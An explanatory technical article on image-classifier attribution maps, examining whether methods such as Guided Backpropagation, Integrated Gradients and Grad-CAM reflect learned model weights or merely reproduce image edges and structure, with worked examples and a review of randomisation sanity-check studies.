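# When interpretability tools recover human perceptual salience instead of model mechanisms

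## Attribution maps, perceptual salience and model-independent controls

An attribution map is an array of scores for how important each part of an input is to a neural network's output. The network is usually an image classifier, which assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of categories. For these networks, software displays the scores as colours over the picture, hottest where the score is highest. Developers use these maps to look for faults in a network. Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025), at the US Food and Drug Administration, write in *Evaluating Explainability* that makers of medical devices increasingly want to build such explanations into their products.

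Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a small bird "junco", and we compare three grey maps of that photograph. An attribution map traces the bird's outline, beak and eye. An edge filter, a fixed calculation that marks sharp changes in brightness, traces much the same lines. A gaze map, a smoothed record of where viewers looked, is blurrier, but its bright patch is also on the bird. Without captions, any of the three could pass for an explanation of why the classifier answered "junco". Yet the edge and gaze maps were made without the classifier, so nothing in them came from it. Whether the attribution map reflects the classifier depends on the method that produced it. This is worth checking because Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) that an edge detector's output looks strikingly like some common attribution maps.

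### What an attribution method computes

An attribution method is a function E(f, x) of a network f and an input x. For an image, it returns one score per pixel, or a coarser grid of scores that is enlarged to the image's size. An edge filter is a function D(x) of the image alone, while a gaze map depends on the image and the people who looked at it. Although E takes f as an argument, its output may barely change when f changes, so researchers have to measure this dependence experimentally.

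Most methods start from S(x), the score the network gives to one class for an image x. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) reasons from a linear classifier, S(x) = w·x + b, in which the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near any one image, and the weights of that function are the **gradient**, ∂S/∂x. The paper's map shows the gradient's absolute value at each pixel, taking the largest across the colour channels. A small change to a bright pixel would change the score a lot.

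**Gradient × input** multiplies each pixel's value by the gradient of the score with respect to that pixel, x ⊙ ∂S/∂x. For a linear model, this product is exactly what the pixel adds to the score.

Gradients have a blind spot, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrated with a network of one input: f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The ReLU, a standard component of these networks, passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. This f climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is therefore zero, and a gradient map gives no credit to the only input there is. Their remedy, **Integrated Gradients**, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline x′ (for photographs, usually a black image) to the actual input:

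IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, with the baseline at 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average slope is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole change in output. In general, the scores sum to S(x) − S(x′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

**Guided Backpropagation** alters the gradient calculation, which passes a signal backwards through the network layer by layer. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) set that signal to zero at every ReLU where either the forward activation or the returning signal is negative. They noted that the result is not a true gradient "but rather an imputed version". The maps are crisp, and *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) describes them as "edge-like".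 SmoothGrad, a common add-on that works with any of these methods, averages the maps of many noisy copies of an image.

**Layer-wise relevance propagation** (LRP) also works backwards, but it shares out the score itself. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, required the total relevance to stay the same from layer to layer, so that the pixel scores add up to the output. In the simplest version, unit k passes its relevance Rₖ down to its inputs in proportion to what each contributed on the way forward:

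Rᵢ←ₖ = Rₖ × aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

Here aᵢ is the activation of input i and wᵢₖ is the weight on its connection. If a unit has relevance 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive relevance 4 and 2.

**Grad-CAM** uses a convolutional network's feature maps instead of the pixels. The network slides small learned filters over the image, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid showing where its pattern appears. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) gives each feature map Aᵏ in the last convolutional layer a weight αₖ, the average of ∂S/∂Aᵏ over the grid, then adds up the weighted maps and keeps the positive part, ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ). On the classifiers VGG and AlexNet, this yields a grid of only 14 × 14 cells, which becomes a soft blob when stretched over the photograph. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies that blob by the Guided Backpropagation map to recover fine detail.

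Selvaraju and colleagues compared several methods on one photograph of a cat and a dog. Grad-CAM highlighted the cat for the class "tiger cat" and the dog for the class "boxer". Guided Backpropagation produced nearly the same picture for both classes. Someone who saw only the "boxer" picture would see the dog in it and could not tell that the choice of class had made almost no difference.

Other methods don't use the network's internals and instead measure how its output changes when the input changes. Zeiler and Fergus used **occlusion** in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). They slid a grey square across an image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. The larger the drop in probability, the more important the covered region. In their photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face changed the network's prediction to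 "tennis ball". **LIME**, proposed in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input. For an image, it typically hides random sets of patches, records the network's output each time, then fits a linear model that predicts the output from which patches were hidden. The model's coefficients are the patch scores.

### Two meanings of "saliency"

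Much of this literature calls its output a saliency map, a term that has a different meaning in vision science. Perceptual salience is the degree to which part of an image stands out to a human viewer through contrast, edges, position or meaning, as a red dot does among white dots. In vision science, a saliency map predicts where people will look, and researchers check it against recorded eye movements. Simonyan and colleagues used the term for a ranking of pixels by their influence on a class score. Researchers have to check that ranking with experiments on the network, not eye movements.

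The two senses of "saliency" are easily confused. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains a pixel with a large gradient as one the network is "looking at", and Selvaraju and colleagues describe a Grad-CAM map as showing "where the model has to look". A standard convolutional classifier applies the same filters across the entire image, so it has no gaze to direct. A reader who has this metaphor in mind will naturally judge the map by whether it highlights where a person would have looked, which is a test of saliency in the vision scientist's sense. The term "attribution map" is therefore safer for the machine-learning kind.

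### Edge filters and gaze maps

Edge-filter outputs and gaze maps are both model-independent, meaning that they are made without using the network. A bright blob in the centre of the frame is also a model-independent map, and it is a stronger baseline than it sounds because human gaze and photographed objects both tend to lie near the centre.

The Laplace filter shows how little an edge map needs. It is a 3 × 3 grid of fixed numbers. At each pixel the calculation adds up the four direct neighbours and subtracts four times the pixel itself. Below, the filter runs along the middle row of a small patch where a dark area (brightness 10) meets a lighter one (brightness 50):

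```
filter         patch                  output, middle row

0   1   0      10  10  10  50  50
1  -4   1      10  10  10  50  50      .   0  40 -40   .
0   1   0      10  10  10  50  50
```

At the second pixel, all four neighbours match the centre, so the result is 40 − 40 = 0. At the third, one neighbour is brighter, so the result is 10 + 10 + 10 + 50 − 40 = 40. On the other side of the boundary, the result is 50 + 50 + 50 + 10 − 200 = −40. After the program drops the minus signs, flat areas are black and the boundary is a bright line two pixels wide. The Sobel filter, the other common choice, compares the brightness on opposite sides of each pixel and gives a similar picture. Neither filter has learned parameters or uses the classifier, so the edge map of the photograph would stay the same if the bird classifier were replaced with a tumour detector or removed.

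A gaze map starts from an eye tracker, a camera system that estimates where on a screen a person is looking. Eyes move in jumps and rest briefly in between, and the resting points are called fixations. Researchers pool the fixations of several viewers, put a small bell-shaped bump on each one and add up the bumps:

G(p) = Σₖ exp(−‖p − pₖ‖² / 2σ²)

Here p is a position in the image, pₖ is the k-th fixation and σ sets the width of the blur. A common choice for σ is about one degree of visual angle, roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length. The blur allows for eye-tracker error and for the small area that people see sharply around each fixation.

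The two maps differ as controls in whether they depend on recognising objects. An edge filter responds equally to a twig and a beak if their contrast is the same. Viewers look at a bird's head partly because they recognise the bird, so a gaze map reflects some knowledge of what is in the picture, which comes from the viewers rather than the model.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Earlier work had often confused the two. The distinction came from research on language and is still used there, for instance in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026). For image maps, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*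 (2026) requires a faithful map to mark every region that substantially influences the output, and no others.

Lago and colleagues describe a hypothetical medical classifier that separates sick from healthy patients by reading patient information printed in the background of the scan. An attribution map that highlights this text would seem absurd to a radiologist, but it is faithful to the model and useful because it exposes the fault. If the map highlighted the tumour instead, the radiologist would find it plausible even though it misrepresented the classifier's decision. Lago and colleagues still recommend testing plausibility before faithfulness and sending only methods that pass both tests to human experts. For a classifier like this one, that order risks rejecting a method that correctly shows what the model relies on.

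An explanation can also improve people's decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right, and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, although every highlight was random. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that faithfulness tests should not involve human judgement, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since every explanation simplifies and will therefore be wrong somewhere.

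Researchers rank the two qualities differently. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) observes that the field has no consensus on what these maps are for. *There is More to Attention* (2025) measures plausibility by how closely a map matches a gaze map, and argues that such measures should take precedence because the maps exist for human readers. But the gaze map itself would then be the ideal explanation of every network trained on the picture.

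Tests of faithfulness also need a strong baseline. The common deletion test removes pixels in order of their scores and tracks how fast the network's confidence falls. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition* (2026) reports such a test of Grad-CAM on 200 photographs of hand signs. The area under the confidence curve was 0.081 when pixels were removed in Grad-CAM's order and 0.211 in random order (lower is better). The margin is wide, but random deletion is a weak baseline because it spreads the damage over the whole frame. A map that merely found the hand, as an edge filter or a central blob might, would probably beat it too. The researchers also scrambled the network's weights, and the maps lost their sharp focus, which is better evidence that Grad-CAM was drawing on what the network had learned.

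Evaluations of attribution maps should measure how much of each map someone could have produced without the network. This requires running the same tests on edge filters, gaze maps and central blobs as on the attribution methods, and crediting a method only for what it achieves beyond them.

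## Trained and randomised networks compared with an edge detector

One way to test how much an attribution map depends on what a network has learned is to randomise the network's weights and make the map again. Adebayo and colleagues did this in 2018 and found that some popular methods gave almost the same map for a trained classifier and a randomised one. Their results started the worry that such maps may reflect the image more than the model.

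### The weight test and the label test

The weight test started with Inception v3, a classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs. The researchers replaced the learned weights in the block nearest the output with random numbers and made new maps. They then randomised the next block down and repeated the process until all 17 blocks were random. The photograph stayed the same, so any change in the map came from the weights. The researchers also randomised one layer at a time while leaving the rest of the network intact, and they repeated the tests on small networks that classify MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (thumbnail pictures of clothes).

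For the label test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the MNIST and Fashion MNIST training images, so that a handwritten 7 might carry the label 2. They trained a network until it reproduced more than 95% of the shuffled labels. The network could do this only by memorising them, and it did no better than guessing on new images. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. They give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If an explanation stays the same after the shuffle, it cannot have explained how a scan relates to its diagnosis. One conference reviewer was not completely convinced, because the features that help a network memorise an image may also help it classify the image, in which case similar maps would be correct. The weight test avoids this difficulty, because a network with random weights has not memorised or learned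 anything.

The researchers measured the similarity of two maps in four ways. Spearman's rank correlation sorts the pixels by score and compares the two orders. It is 1 for the same order, 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for reversed ones. They calculated it once with signed scores and once with absolute values. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern within small windows. The last measure correlates histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which record the directions of lines in each part of a map. When the researchers compared the gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise, all four measures were within 0.002 of zero. However, two smooth maps can still resemble each other by chance, which caused problems with later methods.

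| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients | Object stays visible, signs change | Object stays visible, signs change |
| Guided Backpropagation | Almost no change | Some change, but most of the digit keeps a positive score |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Almost no change | Not described separately |

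Guided Backpropagation also fails in a medical example. The researchers applied it to a network that estimates a child's age from a bone X-ray, and to a copy of that network with random weights. Both maps traced the bones neatly, and the researchers found them "virtually indistinguishable".

Grad-CAM passes less clearly than the table indicates. On Inception v3, its SSIM values were among the highest in the chart, along with those of Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, so by that measure its maps changed about as little as theirs.

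### How absolute values hide a change

Integrated Gradients and gradient × input gave the most confusing results. A viewer could still make out the bird after the researchers had randomised several blocks, and the absolute rank correlation, SSIM and HOG similarity reflected this. But the signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

Both results follow from multiplying by the input. If a dark pixel has value 0.1, a bright one has value 0.9, and the gradient at each is either +1 or −1, their scores are ±0.1 and ±0.9. Randomising the weights makes each score equally likely to be positive or negative. If we ignore the signs, the bright pixel always scores 0.9 and the dark one 0.1, so the absolute rank correlation is always 1 and the map is a copy of the photograph. If we keep the signs, the bright pixel ranks above the dark one only half the time,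 so the correlation averages zero. Real gradients also vary in size, which makes the copy noisier.

The signs matter because a positive score marks evidence for the class and a negative score marks evidence against it. A developer who views only absolute values would miss that half of the scores had changed sign. So whether Integrated Gradients passes the weight test depends on whether the developer displays the signs.

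### What the edge-detector comparison claimed

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the saliency maps of three photographs with the output of an edge detector. Guided Backpropagation and its variants produced the maps most similar to that output, as measured by SSIM. They were also the methods whose maps hardly changed under randomisation. When the researchers multiplied a photograph by its own edge map, which blacks out everything except the edges, its Guided Backpropagation map looked almost the same.

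"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" concludes that looking at a saliency map is a poor way to judge whether it depends on the model. It also warns of confirmation bias, since someone who already knows that the model's answer is "junco" will take the highlighted edges of a bird as the reason for it. The paper suggests that one could reasonably interpret some attribution methods as a kind of image processing that needs no training, such as edge detection or denoising.

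The researchers claimed less than is often attributed to them. They did not say that any of these methods computes an edge filter, and they used the randomisation tests, not the resemblance to edge detection, to show insensitivity to the model. They allowed that a map which ignores the learned weights may still carry information about the network's architecture, and they called the work a stepping stone "rather than a verdict on existing methods". The abstract makes the broader claim that some methods are independent of the model. The experiments support independence from the learned weights, the wording a reviewer had asked for.

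Reviewers of Adebayo and colleagues' paper questioned its comparison with an edge detector. One found the maps only "somewhat similar" to the detector's output, thought the differences might reflect the model, and asked for a quantitative comparison, which the published version gives in its appendix. The same reviewer noticed that the submitted Guided Grad-CAM maps looked identical to the Guided Backpropagation maps, even in a corner where Grad-CAM was zero. Guided Grad-CAM is the product of the other two, so it should have been zero there too. The published paper still reports that Guided Grad-CAM doesn't change after randomisation, and that result deserves less trust than the one for Guided Backpropagation. Another reviewer observed that a network with a single convolutional layer is largely an edge detector itself, so a map of edges might be the right explanation of it.

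### Whether the choice of task produced the failures

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the test images could have caused the failures. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map of the trained network highlights the digit, and a map of a random network may well do the same. The two maps would then match no matter how closely the method followed the network. ImageNet may have a similar problem, since its photographs tend to show one object near the centre.

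In the terms of causal inference, the task is a confounder: it determines what the trained network learns and also which images researchers test it on. Yona and Greenfeld propose to take the difference between trained and random maps over several tasks:

Λ(x) = Σₜ [E(fₜ, x) − E(f′, x)] · Pr(t | x)

Here E is the attribution method, fₜ is a network trained on task t, f′ is a random network, and Pr(t | x) is the probability that image x belongs to task t. The 2018 experiments in effect used only the image's usual task. A method is insensitive to the model only if the difference also disappears on other tasks.

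They then built tasks in which a trained network and a random one should give different maps. In one, they removed the bottom half of 50% of the MNIST digits and trained a network to classify digits as complete or incomplete. On whole digits, its Guided Backpropagation maps looked clearly different from those of a random network. In another task, a digit shared the image with a rectangle, a circle or nothing. They trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the added shape, if any. Each reached 99% accuracy, and the maps highlighted whichever object the network was trained to identify.

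The most realistic task paired two small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, in random positions. The label always came from one group of five classes, which included espresso, and the network had to ignore the other picture. Yona and Greenfeld fine-tuned a ResNet18 classifier on these pairs to about 77% accuracy. In their examples, both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the espresso. The maps for a random network, and for the classifier before fine-tuning, covered both pictures.

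This result refutes the idea that Guided Backpropagation never depends on what a network has learned. It is compatible with the earlier cat-and-dog example, where the method gave nearly the same map for both classes, because that comparison varied the class within one network and this one varied the network. But Yona and Greenfeld's evidence consists of example maps judged by eye, a kind of judgement the 2018 paper had warned against. Their tasks also don't help someone who works with ordinary photographs of single objects. If a map looks the same before and after training, it may show correctly where the object is, but that person can't use it to check whether the training worked.

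Yona and Greenfeld concluded more generally that if the gradient and Guided Backpropagation both pass the test on a well-chosen task, the test is too weak a basis for choosing between them.

### Intact lower layers and noisy maps

Randomising from the output downwards also leaves the lower layers intact, so parts of a faithful map should stay the same. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, write the partly randomised network as g(φ(x)), where φ is the intact lower part and g the random upper part. If φ does not respond to a patch of lake, g(φ(x)) cannot respond to it either, so a faithful map should mark the lake as unimportant before and after randomisation. They randomised everything above layer 12 of the classifier VGG-16 and made maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). The maps still highlighted facial features,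 the outline of a fish and a flagstick, and still marked the lake and the grass as unimportant.

Strong activations also tend to remain influential when they pass through random weights. If one group of units is ten times as active as another group of the same size, the paper's formula gives only about a 3% chance that the weak group outweighs a positive contribution from the strong one. Bright spots in the last intact layer therefore usually stay bright in the map.

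Networks with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, change even less. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34 classifier, its class scores still correlated with the original ones and its LRP map hardly changed. A completely different map would have been wrong, because the network was still doing much the same calculation. These arguments mainly concern partly randomised networks, so they do not by themselves justify Guided Backpropagation, whose maps stayed similar even after all 17 blocks were randomised.

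Binder and colleagues also found a flaw in the similarity measures. SSIM depends on how two maps vary together, which independent noise maps do not. A method that generated fresh noise each time would therefore appear maximally sensitive to the weights and pass the test. Gradients in deep ReLU networks are statistically similar to noise, so this flaw may partly explain the plain gradient's success.

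To check whether the weight test agreed with another measure of faithfulness, they ran a version of the deletion test, replacing the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image one after another with blurred copies. Across 1,000 ImageNet images, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did clearly better than the gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, the reverse of the order in the weight test. This reversal is good evidence that the two tests measure different things, but weaker evidence that Guided Backpropagation is faithful. Blurring changes an image most at sharp edges, so an edge filter might have done just as well, and the comparison did not include one.

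Binder and colleagues accept that changing a model's parameters should change its explanations. They recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation changes the explanations, not to rank the methods that pass.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test. Their smooth version averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing, and it randomises the network from the input end upwards. Their efficient version randomises everything at once and does without a similarity measure. It calculates the complexity ξ of a map as the entropy of a histogram of its scores, which is low when most scores fall into a few bins and high when they spread evenly, and then takes the relative increase:

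(ξ(random) − ξ(trained)) / ξ(trained)

A faithful method should produce a less orderly map for a random network than for a trained one, which gives a positive result. An edge filter would get exactly zero because it doesn't use the network and so produces the same map in both cases.

Smoothing raised the similarity scores of the gradient methods most, as Binder and colleagues' argument implies. But the largest SSIM gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so this noise seems to account for a small part of the differences. The efficient version changed the ranking more and put Guided Backpropagation above the gradient and SmoothGrad, but that is a weak reason to prefer it. Hedström and colleagues also rated the reliability of the tests from 0 to 1, and the original and both repairs scored between 0.52 and 0.74. In some settings,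 a control that assigned random scores outranked Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP.

Every method tested in the later study changed at least somewhat, and the study concluded that all of them pass the yes-or-no form of the test. The 2018 paper had failed Guided Backpropagation because it changed too little to notice. The two verdicts differ mostly because the papers required different amounts of change to pass, and nobody has a principled threshold.

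### Newer methods and vision transformers

Much recent work applies the weight test to vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and use attention to pass information between them. Results from convolutional networks may not carry over to transformers. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 attribution methods on eight networks, using criteria other than the weight test, such as faithfulness and localisation, and found that rankings from convolutional networks did not reliably hold for transformers.

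Some methods still clearly fail. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) introduced several methods that split a network into two simpler parts. One of them, SplitLRP, kept a signed rank correlation of about 1.00 under randomisation, while two others, SplitCAM and SplitGrad, changed strongly. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) randomised whole networks and found that a version of LRP kept a rank correlation of 0.45 on the transformer ViT-B/16. It also found that the paths along which relevance travels back to the input had changed almost completely, even though the maps still looked related. So the method's internal calculation depended on the weights, but much of that dependence disappeared when the method reduced the calculation to one score per pixel.

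*FedXCrop* (2026) tested a crop-disease classifier on 40 images from its apple classes. For Grad-CAM, the rank correlation with the original map was 0.39 after randomising the final classifier and 0.18 for a fully random network. For SmoothGrad, it was 0.81 after randomising the final classifier and the last feature block, and 0.26 for a fully random network. The paper concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails because low-level image structure determines much of its map. By Binder and colleagues' argument, however, the 0.81 may be high because most of the network was still intact. The fully random network is the fairer test, and SmoothGrad's 0.26 there is not far from Grad-CAM's 0.18.

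The choice of similarity measure alone can determine whether an explanation method passes. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) fully randomised a small vision transformer and compared its built-in explanation maps before and after by cosine similarity, which treats each map as a list of numbers and measures the angle between the two lists. The result was 0.963, apparently a bad failure. Yet the rank correlation between patches was negative, and the top tenth of patches overlapped by 10.9%, when chance alone would give 10%. Cosine similarity is high for any two smooth maps without negative scores. For example, the lists (10, 11) and (11, 10) have a cosine of 0.995 although their order is reversed. By contrast, in *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability*, Göller, Amjad and colleagues (2026) found that Grad-CAM scored at or near zero on the original test and both repairs, for three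 convolutional networks at every level of accuracy. On the original test, that would normally count as an excellent pass, but they concluded that these tests do not suit Grad-CAM.

Papers disagree about how well Integrated Gradients performs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a reporting checklist, lists it as passing both the weight test and the label test, but warns that results depend on the implementation, architecture and data. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) says that earlier literature rated it poorly, but reports that it did fairly well on a graph-based model of the Earth system, where the maps had almost no spatial resemblance to the inputs. This fits the explanation above that multiplying by the input reproduces a photograph because its bright and dark areas form a recognisable picture, which need not be true of other kinds of data.

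Some researchers still judge the randomisation test by eye. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) notes that its transformer maps "change visibly" and infers that they depend on learned weights. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) reports from example images that randomisation destroys its maps. Seeing a change is better evidence than seeing a resemblance, because people tend to miss differences between two outlines of the same bird. But a visible change does not show how much of the map stayed the same.

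### What a pass or a failure licenses

If the signed scores still agree closely when the whole network is random, the map can't distinguish a trained network from an untrained one on images of that kind, and a developer should not use it there to look for faults in what the network learned. This result doesn't show that the highlighted region is irrelevant to the trained network, which may well rely on the bird's outline. Nor does it justify dismissing the method for every task, given the espresso and baboon examples. High similarity after randomising only the top layers supports none of these conclusions, because much of the original network is unchanged.

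Passing the randomisation test shows only that the weights affect the map. The effect could be noise, or a change of sign in a map that otherwise copies the photograph. As one reviewer of Adebayo and colleagues put it, the test can identify bad explanations but not really good ones. Researchers who report the test should therefore compare their method with two controls: an edge filter, whose map cannot change, and random noise, whose map changes completely. Scoring close to the noise is not a reason to trust a method, which still needs a separate test of whether the pixels it highlights affect the output.

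## How the structure of an image enters an attribution map

Some attribution methods trace the outline of a bird in a photograph even when applied to a network with random weights, which has learned nothing about birds. The outline must come from the photograph, through the network's architecture or the arithmetic of the attribution method. It can enter the map by several routes, which don't all affect the same methods.

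### Convolution and ReLU

Adebayo and colleagues analysed about the simplest convolutional network possible. It has one small filter, and the output is the sum of the filter's responses after a ReLU. In one dimension, with three filter weights, the output is

S(x) = Σᵢ ReLU(w₋₁xᵢ₋₁ + w₀xᵢ + w₁xᵢ₊₁)

Let aᵢ be 1 if unit i is active, meaning that its response is positive, and 0 if it is not. Each pixel j feeds three units, so its gradient has three terms:

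∂S/∂xⱼ = aⱼ₋₁w₁ + aⱼw₀ + aⱼ₊₁w₋₁

Pixel brightness affects this formula only by determining which units are active. In a flat area of brightness b, every unit's response is b(w₋₁ + w₀ + w₁). Its sign depends only on the sum of the weights, so either all the units there are active or none are. The gradient is therefore constant across flat areas and can change only where the brightness changes.

Here is the calculation for an arbitrary filter, (0.5, −0.9, 0.3), on a signal that steps from 1 to 3:

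```
pixel        1     2     3     4     5     6     7     8
signal       1     1     1     1     3     3     3     3
response     .  -0.1  -0.1   0.5  -1.3  -0.3  -0.3     .
active       .     0     0     1     0     0     0     .
gradient     0     0   0.5  -0.9   0.3     0     0     0
```

Only unit 4 is active, and the gradient is zero everywhere except at the step. Nobody designed this filter to find edges. If we reverse its signs, every unit except unit 4 becomes active. The gradient is then 0.1 in the flat areas and 0.6, −0.8 and 0.4 around the step, so the edge still shows. Some filters miss the edge, such as one with three positive weights, which is active everywhere on this signal and has a flat gradient.

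Adebayo and colleagues found that the gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all behaved like edge detectors on the two-dimensional version of this network. The maps still contain information about the network, since the three numbers at the step in the example are the filter's weights, but a viewer who sees a bright line in a heatmap will not infer the weights from it.

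The importance of this mechanism in deep networks is less clear. Adebayo and colleagues suggested only that something similar might happen when layers are stacked. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) studies a network with many random filters, whose responses enter the class score with random positive and negative weights. The filters' contributions then largely cancel, and the plain gradient comes close to random noise. The image only slightly affects the variance of that noise. Convolution and ReLU alone therefore can't explain why some methods give crisp outlines on a deep random network.

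### Multiplication by the input

As the weight test showed, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients tend to give bright pixels higher scores because they multiply by the image. A pixel with value zero gets a score of zero whatever the weights are, so for a handwritten digit on a black background, even a random network gives a map in the shape of the digit. Adebayo and colleagues isolated the effect by multiplying one image by two random vectors in place of gradients. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (Gupta and Arora, 2019) describes two such products as visually quite similar.

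For a linear model S(x) = w·x, the two methods give the same result. The gradient is w at every point on the path from a black baseline to the image, so its average is also w, and Integrated Gradients gives w ⊙ x. Adebayo and colleagues give half of this, x ⊙ w/2, but the factor of ½ does not follow from the standard definition. With a single input x = 3 and weight w = 2, the output rises from 0 to 6, so by completeness the score must be 6, whereas their formula gives 3. The error doesn't affect their argument, because halving every score leaves the picture unchanged.

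In a nonlinear model, brightness can even change which input looks more important. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) gives a function of two inputs that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when neither is above 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are. At both (1.5, 1.5) and (4, 4), the output is three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂. Yet Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives x₁ and x₂ scores of 2.5 and 3.5 at the first point, and 10 and 6 at the second. The scores reflect the whole path from the baseline, and more of the path to the brighter point, (4, 4), lies in the region where the output is more sensitive to x₁.

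The baseline determines which pixels get no credit. If a classifier recognises a bird by its black cap, a map made with a black baseline would give the cap no credit. A white baseline would cause the same problem for white pixels. Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, defend black on the grounds that people and models both read an image from its pixel values, which start at zero. They also show that the object detector DETR still outputs boxes and class scores for an all-black image, so black is not neutral for the network.

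Some other methods inherit this behaviour. Gupta and Arora note that in ReLU networks without bias terms (the constants a layer adds to its inputs), gradient × input is equivalent to the LRP-ε rule and to a version of DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its value on a reference image. The 2026 paper *Feature salience* found that the main patterns in maps from Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε resembled those from a Laplace filter.

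Multiplying the gradient by the input still preserves a good deal of information about the network. In a ReLU network without biases, scaling the image scales the output by the same factor, so S(λx) = λS(x). Differentiating both sides with respect to λ at λ = 1 gives x·∇S = S(x), so the gradient × input scores add up exactly to the class score. Gupta and Arora found that in VGG-19, which has biases, the sum still rises roughly linearly with the class score. But this constrains only the total, not where in the image the scores fall. The signs of the scores are more informative. When Gupta and Arora made maps of a handwritten 3 for several classes, the 3 was visible in all of them, but the maps for "7" and "5" gave positive scores to pixels that belong in those digits.

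Their remedy keeps a pixel only if the chosen class gives it a higher positive score, or a lower negative one, than every other class does. On a random network with many classes, almost no pixel meets this condition, so the map is nearly blank and easily passes the randomisation test. The remedy does remove the copy of the photograph, but passing the test is weaker evidence that the remaining pixels on a trained network are the ones that matter, since making a map sparse would help it pass whether or not they do.

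### How Guided Backpropagation rebuilds the photograph

Guided Backpropagation doesn't multiply by the image, but Nie and colleagues proved that on a random network it approximately reproduces it. Their network compares each small patch y of the image with N random filters wᵢ. It passes the responses through a ReLU and adds them up with random weights Vᵢ to get a class score. For each patch, Guided Backpropagation then computes

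Σᵢ max(Vᵢ, 0) · wᵢ · [wᵢ·y > 0]

where the square bracket is 1 if the filter responds to the patch and 0 if it does not.

The proof treats each patch and filter as a vector with one entry per pixel. A filter responds only if it is less than 90 degrees from the patch. Random filters point in every direction, so the ones that respond are spread evenly around the patch. When we add them up, their sideways parts cancel and the sum points in the direction of the patch. If the weights are Gaussian with standard deviation c, the average of wᵢ·[wᵢ·y > 0] over all filters wᵢ is (c/√2π) · y/‖y‖, where y is the patch and ‖y‖ is its length.

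The coefficients max(Vᵢ, 0) are never negative and are independent of the filters. Their average is also c/√2π, so the sum is about N(c²/2π) · y/‖y‖, a scaled copy of the patch. This result does not depend on the class, because the Vᵢ have the same average for every class.

A patch of two pixels shows why the negative coefficients must be removed. Suppose its values are (1, 0) and two filters respond to it, (1, 1) and (1, −1). With coefficients of 1 and 1, the filters add up to (2, 0), which is twice the patch. With coefficients of 1 and −1, as the plain gradient might have, they add up to (0, 2), which highlights the black pixel. Over many filters, coefficients of both signs average out to zero and leave noise.

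The last step puts the patches back in their places. If all the patches have about the same length, the result is proportional to the image x. In real photographs, dark patches are shorter than bright ones, so dividing by the length brightens the dark patches. Even on a random network, then, we should expect to see the image with its contrast evened out.

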